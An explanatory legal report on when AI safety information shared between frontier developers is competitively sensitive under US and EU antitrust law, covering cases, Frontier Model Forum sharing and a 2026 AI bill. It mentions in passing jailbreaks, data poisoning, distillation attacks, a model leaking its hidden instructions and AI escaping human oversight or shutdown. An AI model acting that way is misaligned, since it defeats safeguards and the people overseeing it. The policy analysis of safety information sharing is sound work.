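# Which AI Safety Information Is Competitively Sensitive Under Antitrust Law

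## Why does sharing AI safety information raise an antitrust question?

Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, limits what rival companies may agree on and, less strictly, what they may tell one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) sell access to competing models, often to the same customers. They also face the same safety problems. For example, a researcher at one company may discover a way of tricking its model into helping with a biological weapon, and the trick may work on a competitor's model too. Warning the competitor can make both models safer, but it also gives a rival non-public information, and US courts have been wary of private exchanges of information between rivals for about a century.

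AI safety information includes reports of incidents and near misses, results of tests for dangerous capabilities, intelligence about who is abusing models, and descriptions of protective techniques. Most of it is technical, but some also reveals commercial facts, such as what a company plans to release, whom it serves or how much computing power it has. Information is *competitively sensitive* when it is non-public and would help a rival predict or influence how a company will compete, for example on price, output, customers, costs or new products. An *information exchange* is any passing of information between competitors, directly or through a third party, in one direction or both. This includes a warning sent through an industry body, even if no one replies.

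### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, since every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw almost any commercial contract. A plaintiff therefore has to show that separate parties made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

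Because Section 1 requires an agreement, it does not cover a good deal of conduct. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of a developer that decides on its own to pause work on a model. Section 1 is unlikely to apply because the developer has agreed with nobody. Rivals also do not break the law merely by watching one another and acting in parallel. There must also be an express or implied understanding between them.

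Courts have two main methods for deciding whether an agreement is reasonable. They condemn some agreements *per se*, without examining their effects, because they have learned from experience that such agreements almost always harm competition. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall into this class, and a company that has fixed prices cannot defend itself by showing that the prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, examining the market and asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. The choice of method often matters more than any later step in the case, because a per se plaintiff needs to prove little beyond the agreement itself, while a rule-of-reason plaintiff usually needs economists and years of litigation.

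Several kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil suits, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' statutes. Businesses and consumers can also sue, and they recover three times their actual damages if they win. According to an FTC statement quoted by Felstead, private parties bring most US antitrust suits. This is awkward for a company's lawyers, because an assurance from the federal agencies does not bind its customers or a state such as California.

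### Two ways an exchange can break the law

An exchange of information can be evidence of a wider agreement. Suppose two manufacturers swap next month's price lists, and a week later both raise prices by the same amount. Even without a written deal, a court may infer from the swap and the matching increases that they agreed to fix prices, which is illegal per se.

An exchange of information can also be an unlawful restraint without any wider agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not promised to keep to any price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the practice tended to stabilise prices in a market with few large sellers. The understanding that each company would answer when a competitor asked was the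 agreement that Section 1 requires. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that such exchanges can also make markets work better and are not illegal per se, so courts judge them under the rule of reason.

Both theories apply fairly easily to AI. Two developers might tell each other every month how their unreleased models score on dangerous-capability tests. Even without a promise to slow down, each would know how close the other is, and the one ahead would feel less pressure to move quickly. This would fit the theory of *Container*, except that the developers would be sharing information about progress instead of price. If both then postponed a release, a plaintiff could cite the monthly exchanges as evidence of an agreement to delay, which closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

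Plaintiffs have already tried to build a case of roughly the second sort. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the development of their models and so made the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or minutes. They treat an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer and his rivals' public replies as the acceptance. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that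 his company need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as signs that the companies knew the legal risk.

These are allegations, and they concern a supposed slowdown agreement, which is very different from an exchange of jailbreak prompts. But the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their theory does not depend on anyone having been insincere.

### Who exchanges what

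The main standing channel between frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit launched in July 2023. *The AI Security Landscape*, by FMF executive director Meserole (2026), lists six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all parties to the forum's information-sharing agreement. SpaceXAI and the smaller start-ups are not members.

The Forum made that agreement public in March 2025, in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Participation is voluntary, and the agreement has three categories:

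- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), adversarial inputs (data that someone has crafted to make a model err) and data poisoning (tampering with the material on which a model trains).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about potential attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack.
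- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

This list does not include prices, customers or launch plans, and the Forum describes the scope as narrow and aimed at protecting national security and public safety. However, the third category is closely related to the companies' products. When a company shares that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, it also reveals something about how powerful its next product will be.

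The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had since shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which a legitimate scientist or an attacker might make. The Forum stated that its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law. It also planned a trial of sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It gave no figures and did not explain how the compliance arrangements work. Felstead had already noted in 2025 that few details of the mechanism were public, so outsiders have to take most of this on trust.

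Developers also deal with one another directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on models the other had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulatory scrutiny may be why they did not test unreleased models. This is a reasonable guess, but ordinary commercial caution would have led to the same choice.

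### Does legal doubt keep companies quiet?

Developers have said for some time that they want clearer law. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Anthropic asked regulators for "guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead). That year, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor (a stated set of conditions under which conduct is exempt or will go unchallenged), "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would probably not allow significant communication between rank-and-file employees of the leading companies.

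Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the same prediction and explains how the deterrent works day to day. Antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a researcher who wants to call a counterpart at another company first has to wait for a lawyer. Busy researchers may not bother, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to ask. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a proposed exchange, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw.

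There is also less official guidance than there used to be. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in July 2026 they were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Until they decide, a cautious in-house lawyer can hardly assume that they will accept such a collaboration.

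The most specific testimony comes from Chris Meserole of the FMF, who told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that antitrust law had forced "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He said the Forum had not discussed how to counter it. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

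None of this evidence measures how much sharing antitrust law has prevented. The Institute for Law & AI offered a forecast. The account in Just Security draws partly on off-the-record remarks by company employees, and its writers had an interest in the question because they had developed their own legislative proposal and supported a July 2026 bill to protect such sharing. The companies have an interest too. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, publicly doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Perhaps the best evidence comes from the enforcers, who had nothing to gain by reporting the problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies were hesitating to share information about cyber threats because their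 advisers had warned them about antitrust.

Commercial rivalry also explains some of the silence. A company that tells a competitor about a failed safeguard reveals something embarrassing, and it may want to keep secret a protective technique that took a year to develop. Just Security describes antitrust fear as "a central factor" but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Outsiders can't easily distinguish antitrust fear from rivalry, because a company that would rather not share can cite legal advice.

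Six large rivals signed the FMF agreement under existing law, after the Forum spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers to define what it would cover. This is evidence against the stronger claims that the law forbids such sharing. The law seems instead to make sharing slow and expensive. Miller, writing from private practice, takes a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

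### What a safety motive is worth

The Supreme Court has come close to ruling out safety as a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh that argument. Under the rule of reason, courts examine a restraint's effects on competition, and a defendant may not justify the restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

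One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this decision as arguably barring the agencies from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm. Another noted that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Yet most of the panel thought existing law could accommodate genuine safety cooperation, preferably with some guidance from the agencies. These views are compatible because an exchange that leaves the companies competing as hard as before does not harm competition, so it does not need to be justified by its safety benefits.

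Suppose one developer tells another about a prompt that defeats a safety filter. If the sender shares only the prompt, the model's reply and a suggested repair, the recipient learns little beyond how to fix its own filter. If the sender also names the customer whose account produced the prompt, or mentions that the flaw has delayed its next model by six weeks, the recipient learns of a sale it might win or a launch it might beat. It also matters who receives the message, because a security engineer will patch a filter, while a product manager may change a launch date. Since either version could be sent under the subject line "safety incident", each item should be judged by what a rival could learn from it about how the sender will compete, and by what the people who receive it are free to do with that knowledge.

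## What makes a piece of information competitively sensitive?

No US statute defines competitively sensitive information, so courts and agencies weigh several factors. The US government's note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) lists eight: the nature and quantity of the information, its age, the parties' intent, the structure of the industry, whether the information is already public, who runs the exchange, how often it happens, and whether safeguards limit what each participant sees.

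The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) come closer to defining competitively sensitive information, which they call commercially sensitive. Information qualifies if a company in a properly competitive market would need to protect it to keep or improve its position. Article 101, the EU's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies when an exchange of such information is likely to influence competitors' strategy by making them less uncertain about the market.

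Information is competitively sensitive mainly when it reduces rivals' uncertainty about a company's *strategic variables*, the things it decides in order to compete: price, quantity, capacity, quality, product features and release dates. A fact that reveals nothing about these is usually not competitively sensitive, even if it is secret, valuable and embarrassing.

### The oil companies' salary surveys

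The best-known modern US case on the subject is *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Roberta Todd sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies on behalf of Exxon's managerial, professional and technical staff. Together the companies earned 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue and employed about the same share of its workers. She alleged that they regularly shared details of what they paid such staff and used this information to hold salaries down.

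The companies allegedly shared pay information through two surveys and in meetings. One survey used certain jobs at Chevron as benchmarks, and each of the other companies reported what it paid for its nearest equivalents. The other covered thirty families of jobs, broken down by level, experience and education. The companies received new results from it several times a year. A consulting firm compiled the answers, but a company could obtain a subset drawn from as few as three competitors. Personnel staff also met at least three times a year and discussed current and future salary budgets. According to the complaint, Exxon tracked the salary adjustment it would need to stay in line with competitors, and that figure fell from 6.5 percent in 1991 to zero in 1995.

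The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Second Circuit revived it. At that stage the judges had to take Todd's allegations as true, so they did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. Judge Sonia Sotomayor's opinion still gave later courts a checklist by asking how current and specific the salary data was and whether anyone outside the companies could see it. She also treated the regular meetings as a reason for suspicion, and the use of an outside consultant did not protect the arrangement from the suit.

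### Seven factors

Subject matter counts for most, because some information is itself a strategic variable or a forecast of one. The European Commission lists exchanges that past decisions have condemned as restrictions "by object", the EU's rough equivalent of per se illegality. They concerned:

- current prices and future pricing intentions
- current and future production capacity
- current or future commercial strategy
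- forecasts of current and future demand
- forecasts of future sales
- future product characteristics that matter to consumers

AI developers will find future product characteristics the hardest kind of competitively sensitive information to avoid sharing. For example, a developer might warn its rivals that its next model can work unattended for a week and so needs a new kind of monitoring. That warning conveys safety information, but it also reveals what a future product can do.

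The European Commission also lists subjects that are generally harmless, including "health and safety matters", but that entry covers only non-confidential technical issues relevant to the industry in general. Much of what frontier developers want to share is confidential and concerns one company's model, so calling it safety information does not bring it under that entry.

One of the Commission's worked examples comes close to AI safety. Manufacturers who expect stricter environmental rules meet to agree on a lobbying position, and they compare the environmental characteristics of their existing products. This is lawful as long as the information is historical and does not reveal any manufacturer's market strategy. If they go on to discuss products in development, they may reach an understanding that none of them will sell anything cleaner than the law requires, which would be a restriction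 by object. With safety in place of environmental performance, the example could describe AI developers meeting before a new safety law.

Age matters because old information usually reveals little about what a company will do next. In past cases the European Commission treated company-specific data more than a year old as historical, but it sets no fixed limit. It considers the age of the data that companies in the market normally use to make decisions. In one case an EU court found past auction results highly relevant because competitors could use them when bidding for future contracts. AI test results can go out of date within months, but age alone may be a poor guide to their sensitivity. If a developer runs a cyberattack test in March on a model due for release in December, the result will be seven months old in October but will still describe a future product. The same result for a model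 that the developer has already replaced would be of little use to a rival.

A figure for one identifiable company is more sensitive than an average across several, partly because it shows the others which company has stopped acting in line with them. Averages are usually safer, but the European Commission makes an exception for markets with a very small, stable group of sellers, where an average may still be sensitive because it can reveal that *some* company has done so. For example, if six developers pool the number of weeks they spend testing a model before release, and the average drops from ten weeks to eight, each of them knows that at least one competitor has sped up and may decide to do the same.

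Detail can make information about a company's own situation more sensitive. A developer might say that long role-play conversations sometimes defeat its safeguards. If it also gives the failure rate for each product, language and subscription tier, a rival's sales staff can see where the developer's service is weakest. Analysis can also make information more sensitive. The European Commission notes that raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, especially if each recipient processes the raw data differently. By that reasoning, a file of attack prompts is safer to share than a chart ranking the sender's products by how often the prompts work.

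Publication lowers the risk because it removes the rivals' private advantage and lets customers or workers use the information too. The oil companies had kept their survey results from their employees. Judge Sotomayor, quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit*, reasoned that sharing the results with employees might have made them "more sensitive to salary increases" and so offset some of the harm.

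The European Commission's 2023 guidelines ask whether information is readily accessible to all competitors and customers, and do not count it as public if the cost of collecting it would deter them. The 2011 guidelines expressed much the same idea with a phrase the 2023 text drops, "genuinely public", meaning that everyone can obtain the information equally easily. A fact that a rival could piece together by telephoning dozens of customers may therefore still be private. A test score in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model, is public, but sharing an unpublished breakdown of that score privately can still restrict competition.

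Frequent exchanges let companies follow one another's conduct closely. In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court observed that genuine competitors do not give their rivals "daily, weekly and monthly reports of the minutest details of their business", a remark quoted in the US note to the OECD. Whether exchanges are too frequent depends on how fast companies make decisions. Petrol stations may change their prices several times a day, so for them a quarterly report would be infrequent. A developer may spend months preparing a model for release, so a monthly call about its test results would let a rival follow the whole process. Even a single exchange can raise concerns if the information is sensitive.

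The last factor is market concentration. In a market of two hundred chatbot makers, news that one company's safety filter keeps failing would hardly affect the others' plans. Among six frontier developers, each recipient would learn that one of its main competitors was in trouble. However, frontier AI is not a stable market, and the European Commission considers coordination less likely in unstable markets, where new companies often enter or existing ones grow quickly. An economist for the defendants would probably start with this argument.

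Concentration also creates a risk for companies outside the exchange. If the participants hold most of the market and share something that a company needs to compete, everyone else falls behind. The European Commission's guidelines cite a 2022 decision on an Irish insurance database whose participants held 98 percent of the market. SpaceXAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, might have a similar complaint if the members shared with one another a protective technique that business customers had come to expect.

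### The former health-care safety zone

Weighing seven factors before every exchange is slow, and for years the US agencies offered one industry something simpler. In statements on health care issued in 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC described surveys of prices and pay among hospitals, doctors and other providers that they would not challenge "absent extraordinary circumstances". According to the US note to the OECD, a survey fell inside this safety zone if it met these conditions:

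- A third party managed it.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 percent of a statistic.
- Nobody could identify what any particular provider charged or paid.

The Justice Department applied similar terms in 2007, when it said it would not oppose a survey of small and medium-sized trucking companies. Third parties would run the survey, the data would be at least three months old, and the organisers would publish only combined results from five or more companies.

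A six-member AI exchange could meet these conditions if it shared only statistics. Suppose each member of the Frontier Model Forum told a Forum employee how many serious jailbreaks it had found in a quarter, and the employee waited more than three months before circulating the average. The Forum could serve as the third party, since the agencies accepted trade associations in that role. Six contributors are enough, although the exchange would have to stop if two of them dropped out. The 25 percent limit is restrictive because the average share among six contributors is about 17 percent, so no member could report more than one and a half times the average.

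Anonymity would be the hardest condition to meet in such a small group. If the six members average 12 jailbreaks, the total is 72. A member that reported 10 can work out that the other five reported 62. If four of those five have published their own figures, which total 46, the remaining company must have reported 16. The employee could circulate a range instead of an exact average, but the result would be less useful.

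An urgent warning would fail most of the safety zone's conditions because it is new, it comes from one company, and the recipients often need to know which model has the flaw. Failing those conditions would not have made the warning unlawful, because the agencies generally judged exchanges outside the zone under the rule of reason. They had also designed the zone for prices and wages, which are far more sensitive than a jailbreak prompt.

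Nobody can rely on the zone today. The agencies withdrew the health-care statements and later their general guidelines on collaboration, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. Those guidelines contained a different zone, for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, has asked the agencies to restore that zone, but the Forum's six members would very probably exceed the limit. The health-care conditions are still a useful guide for designing an exchange, because each makes it harder to work out what a particular competitor is doing now.

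### Trade secrets, personal data and dangerous information

Companies often label as "confidential" several kinds of information that the law treats differently. A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests may qualify. A rival that learned the method could copy it, but would not necessarily learn what the owner planned to charge or when it would release a model. Sharing know-how can even increase competition, and may be essential to joint research, according to the US note to the OECD. Trade secrets and competitively sensitive information overlap more under the EU definition, which covers anything a company needs to protect to maintain its competitive position.

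Information can also be competitively sensitive without being a trade secret. Suppose a developer's sales staff tell fifty customers about next month's price rise without asking them to keep it confidential. The developer would struggle to claim the new price as a trade secret, but a competitor that heard it from the developer would still have received competitively sensitive information.

The owner of a trade secret can choose to share it and use a non-disclosure agreement to keep it from spreading further. But the owner's consent is no defense under antitrust law, which protects customers and the competitive process. A non-disclosure agreement between two rivals does not help either if those rivals are the companies that should not have the information.

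*Personal data* is information about an identifiable person, and privacy law governs its use. In one European Commission example, social media platforms share the name, address, email and IP address of someone selling counterfeit goods. This is all personal data, but the Commission considers it unlikely to be commercially sensitive. The same would usually be true of the email address of a fraudster who used a free chatbot account to write scam messages. By contrast, a developer's forecast of next year's subscriptions is highly sensitive but identifies nobody. Removing names from a file may therefore solve the privacy problem without changing the antitrust problem.

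Some information is *dangerous to publish* because readers could use it to cause harm. During a safety test, for example, a model might produce workable instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. The instructions don't reveal the developer's prices or plans, but the fact that an unreleased model could write them might. A planned price cut is competitively sensitive, but readers could not use it to hurt anyone.

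Antitrust lawyers usually regard publication as a point in an information exchange's favor because it suggests that the members have nothing to hide. But some safety information, such as pathogen instructions or a working jailbreak, is too dangerous to publish. A developer can still publish the rules of the exchange and the general types of problem that members report, and limit the dangerous details to the engineers who need them.

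### A test in two steps

The definition and the factors come down to two questions about each item in a message:

1. What could a rival infer from it about a strategic variable?
2. Would knowing that change how the rival competes?

Information is competitively sensitive if a rival could infer something new from it and would price, launch, invest or sell differently as a result. Whether sharing it was illegal also depends on whether there was an agreement and what effect it had.

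The first question assumes a well-informed recipient who will combine the message with everything else it knows. For example, if a developer has released its last few models about six weeks after finishing their biological tests, a rival that hears "We have finished the biological tests on our new model" can estimate the launch date, even though the message sounds purely technical. Age, aggregation, detail and publication belong under this question because they affect how much the recipient can infer.

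The second question is whether the information could change a rival's commercial conduct. A rival that repairs its own filter after a warning has changed its behavior, but ordinarily not the way it competes. Market concentration matters because a company has more reason to react to one of five competitors than to one of two hundred. Frequency matters because regular updates let a company keep adjusting. The direction of the change does not matter at this stage, so news of a six-week delay is sensitive whether it leads a rival to relax or to hurry to launch first.

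EU law makes the second question easier for enforcers. The European Commission may presume that a company that receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market takes it into account, unless the company publicly distances itself from the disclosure or reports it to the authorities. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Under the US rule of reason, a plaintiff generally has to show that the exchange harmed competition or was likely to harm it.

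In the earlier example of a warning about a safety filter, the prompt itself reveals nothing about a strategic variable, so it fails the test at the first part. The delay to the sender's next model meets both parts. If the developer mentioned that a chatbot it withdrew last year used to disclose its hidden instructions, that would meet only the first part. A competitor would learn something about quality but would have no reason to change its plans, because the product is no longer on sale.

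## What lines have agencies and lawmakers already drawn?

US agencies and lawmakers have already distinguished some kinds of security information that rivals may normally share from kinds they may not. They did this first for cyberattacks, through a Justice Department and FTC policy statement in April 2014 and a statute that Congress passed in December 2015. A bill from July 2026 would do something similar for AI. It copies much of the statute's wording but omits the statute's exclusions for customer lists and plans for future competition.

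### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The DOJ and FTC issued their policy statement to reassure companies that hesitated to warn one another about hackers. According to Alston Privacy's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, the statement covers incident reports, alerts, threat signatures (patterns that software uses to recognise a known attack) and indicators, such as the internet address an attacker used. The agencies described this material as "typically very technical in nature" and contrasted it with "current or future prices and output or business plans", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They thought sharing it was unlikely, in the abstract, to make companies more able or willing to raise prices or cut output, quality, service or innovation.

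The Department of Justice announced that companies could share threat information without competitive concerns if they had "proper safeguards in place". The National Law Review quotes both agencies as also warning against using such sharing as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition".

The statement built on a Justice Department decision from 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that electricity companies fund, had asked whether its members could exchange information about cybersecurity. The Department approved the plan, under which members would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI developers would not always be able to avoid discussing future product innovation, so the agencies' reasoning applies much better to sharing a jailbreak prompt than to sharing a capability test on an unreleased model.

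The statement also had little legal force. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that it gave companies neither a safe harbor nor protection from liability, which many had hoped to get from legislation.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress supplied that protection the next year with an antitrust exemption. Under it, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with an attack, for cybersecurity purposes. But under a savings clause, section 1507(e), nothing in the Act permits companies to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise, boycott or engage in "exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning".

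This is the clearest list of competitively sensitive information that Congress has written for a security exchange. The list does not make exchanging that information illegal. A company that shares a customer list loses the Act's protection for doing so, and a court would then judge the exchange under ordinary antitrust rules, usually the rule of reason.

The Act covers some AI safety information, such as a flaw in the servers that run a model or the method a thief used to copy the model from them. It would not cover a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen, because the test does not involve an attack on a computer. Whether it covers distillation is less clear. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely breaches a consumer's terms of service, and a company may distill a rival's model by opening ordinary accounts and asking many questions. Using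 false names and stolen payment cards would probably go beyond a mere breach of terms, but this is not certain.

Companies also cannot count on the Act remaining in force, which undermines the certainty that is its main benefit to them. It has lapsed several times in the past two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). In September 2026 Congress extended it only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want a renewal through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*,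 2026). A House spending bill would extend the Act for another short period.

### The six risks in the 2026 AI bill

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the AI bill on 23 July 2026, as S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies exchange information, and lend one another staff, software or data, to deal with six risks:

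- theft, distillation, weaponisation, training, development or deployment of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, that is reasonably likely to have a significant effect on security or public health
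- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI without human direction and so creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The bill resolves the doubt about distillation by treating systematic querying designed to copy a model's abilities as unauthorised access. Its sponsors treat such copying as the main reason for the bill. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models.

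The six risks are close to the subjects of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but they leave out much everyday safety work. For example, a developer might send rivals test prompts showing that long conversations can lead its chatbot to encourage self-harm. That problem is serious but isn't one of the six, so the developer would have to rely on existing law, which probably allows the exchange anyway. The bill also wouldn't normally protect a joint effort to stop an American start-up from distilling its competitors' models, unless the copying also created one of the six risks.

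### Purpose, reuse and proof

A company that shares information under the bill must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines that phrase to allow other purposes if they account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. A company would probably keep the exemption if an engineer mentioned a launch date in passing, but companies that spent half a meeting on launch dates could lose it for the whole meeting, including the half about safety.

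Recipients must also use what they receive for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A recipient that passes a warning to its sales team therefore risks losing its own exemption. The sender keeps its protection if it acted in good faith, which is sensible because a sender cannot supervise a competitor's staff.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must raise it and show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. The 2015 Act, by contrast, requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit over sharing that followed the Act's rules. Under the AI bill, a plaintiff who disputes the company's motives could often keep a case going long enough to demand internal emails. The bill may therefore help companies win lawsuits without saving them much of the cost of litigation.

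The bill goes further on state law than a federal agency could. It borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws consistent with the federal ones, and adds that state laws count as consistent to the extent that they do not conflict. A company could therefore probably use the exemption against a claim under California law too.

### Customer lists and future plans

The AI bill has its own savings clause, which matches the 2015 clause word for word up to "price or cost information" and stops there.

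| Conduct or information | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Price or cost information | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customer lists | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Information on future competitive planning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| What the exclusions apply to | The whole Act | Sharing and assistance, but not coordinated delay |

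The omission is probably deliberate, since the clause ends at the same place in two other amendments. Representative Bob Latta offered the first, an earlier version, in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Schiff and Jim Banks offered the second in July (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 801*, 2026). The sponsors' summary does not explain the change. Courts often presume that lawmakers who copy a clause and leave words out meant to do so, and a defendant would make that argument.

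Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into software that controls power stations. It sends its rivals a description of the flaw, a list of forty utilities that use both its product and the vulnerable software, and the model's planned launch date, so that everyone knows how long they have to fix the problem. Under the 2015 Act, the description would be exempt, but the customer list and the launch date would not. Under the AI bill, the developer could claim protection for all three by proving that it shared them only to protect the power stations.

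There are practical reasons for a looser rule. Developers that want to trace a distillation campaign may need to compare details of suspicious accounts, including details from customer records. If the sponsors had kept the 2015 wording, companies might have worried that it excluded both these comparisons and warnings about unreleased models.

But the bill makes up for the missing words mainly by regulating companies' motives and their later use of the information, and neither fully removes the risk to competition. A safety engineer who learns that a rival's launch is ten weeks away may tell the sales team nothing but still argue against rushing their own launch when a manager asks. Congress could reduce the problem by restoring the eight missing words and adding narrow exceptions for accounts that a developer reasonably suspects of abuse and for facts about a future model that recipients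 need to respond to a danger. The exclusion would still cover a full customer list or a product schedule.

The bill excludes all price and cost information, including the costs of safety work. As with the 2015 clause, exclusion does not make an exchange illegal, so ordinary antitrust law would apply if two developers compared their testing budgets.

### Coordinated delay

The bill treats agreements to slow down separately from information sharing. Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if the only purpose was to reduce covered risks. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires advance notice only for these restrictions, although the sponsors' summary gives the impression that every coordinated action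 needs it.

The companies would not need the Department's approval, and the bill sets neither a waiting period nor a maximum length for the delay. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why several companies had postponed their models at the same time. The government could seek a court order to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the government showed that the delay would probably increase AI security risks overall. A delay that reduced those risks would be safe from such an order even if it greatly harmed competition.

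Earlier versions left enforcers with more power. Latta's June amendment required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed the exemption if it determined that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The bill drops the FTC's role and the general power to remove the exemption on that ground. It also protects the agreement to delay itself, whereas the June and July amendments protected only exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. Protecting the agreement changes antitrust law much more than protecting an exchange of jailbreak prompts. Four subscribers are already suing over an alleged slowdown agreement, and such an agreement would qualify under the bill only if the companies had notified the Department first.

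### The defense bill

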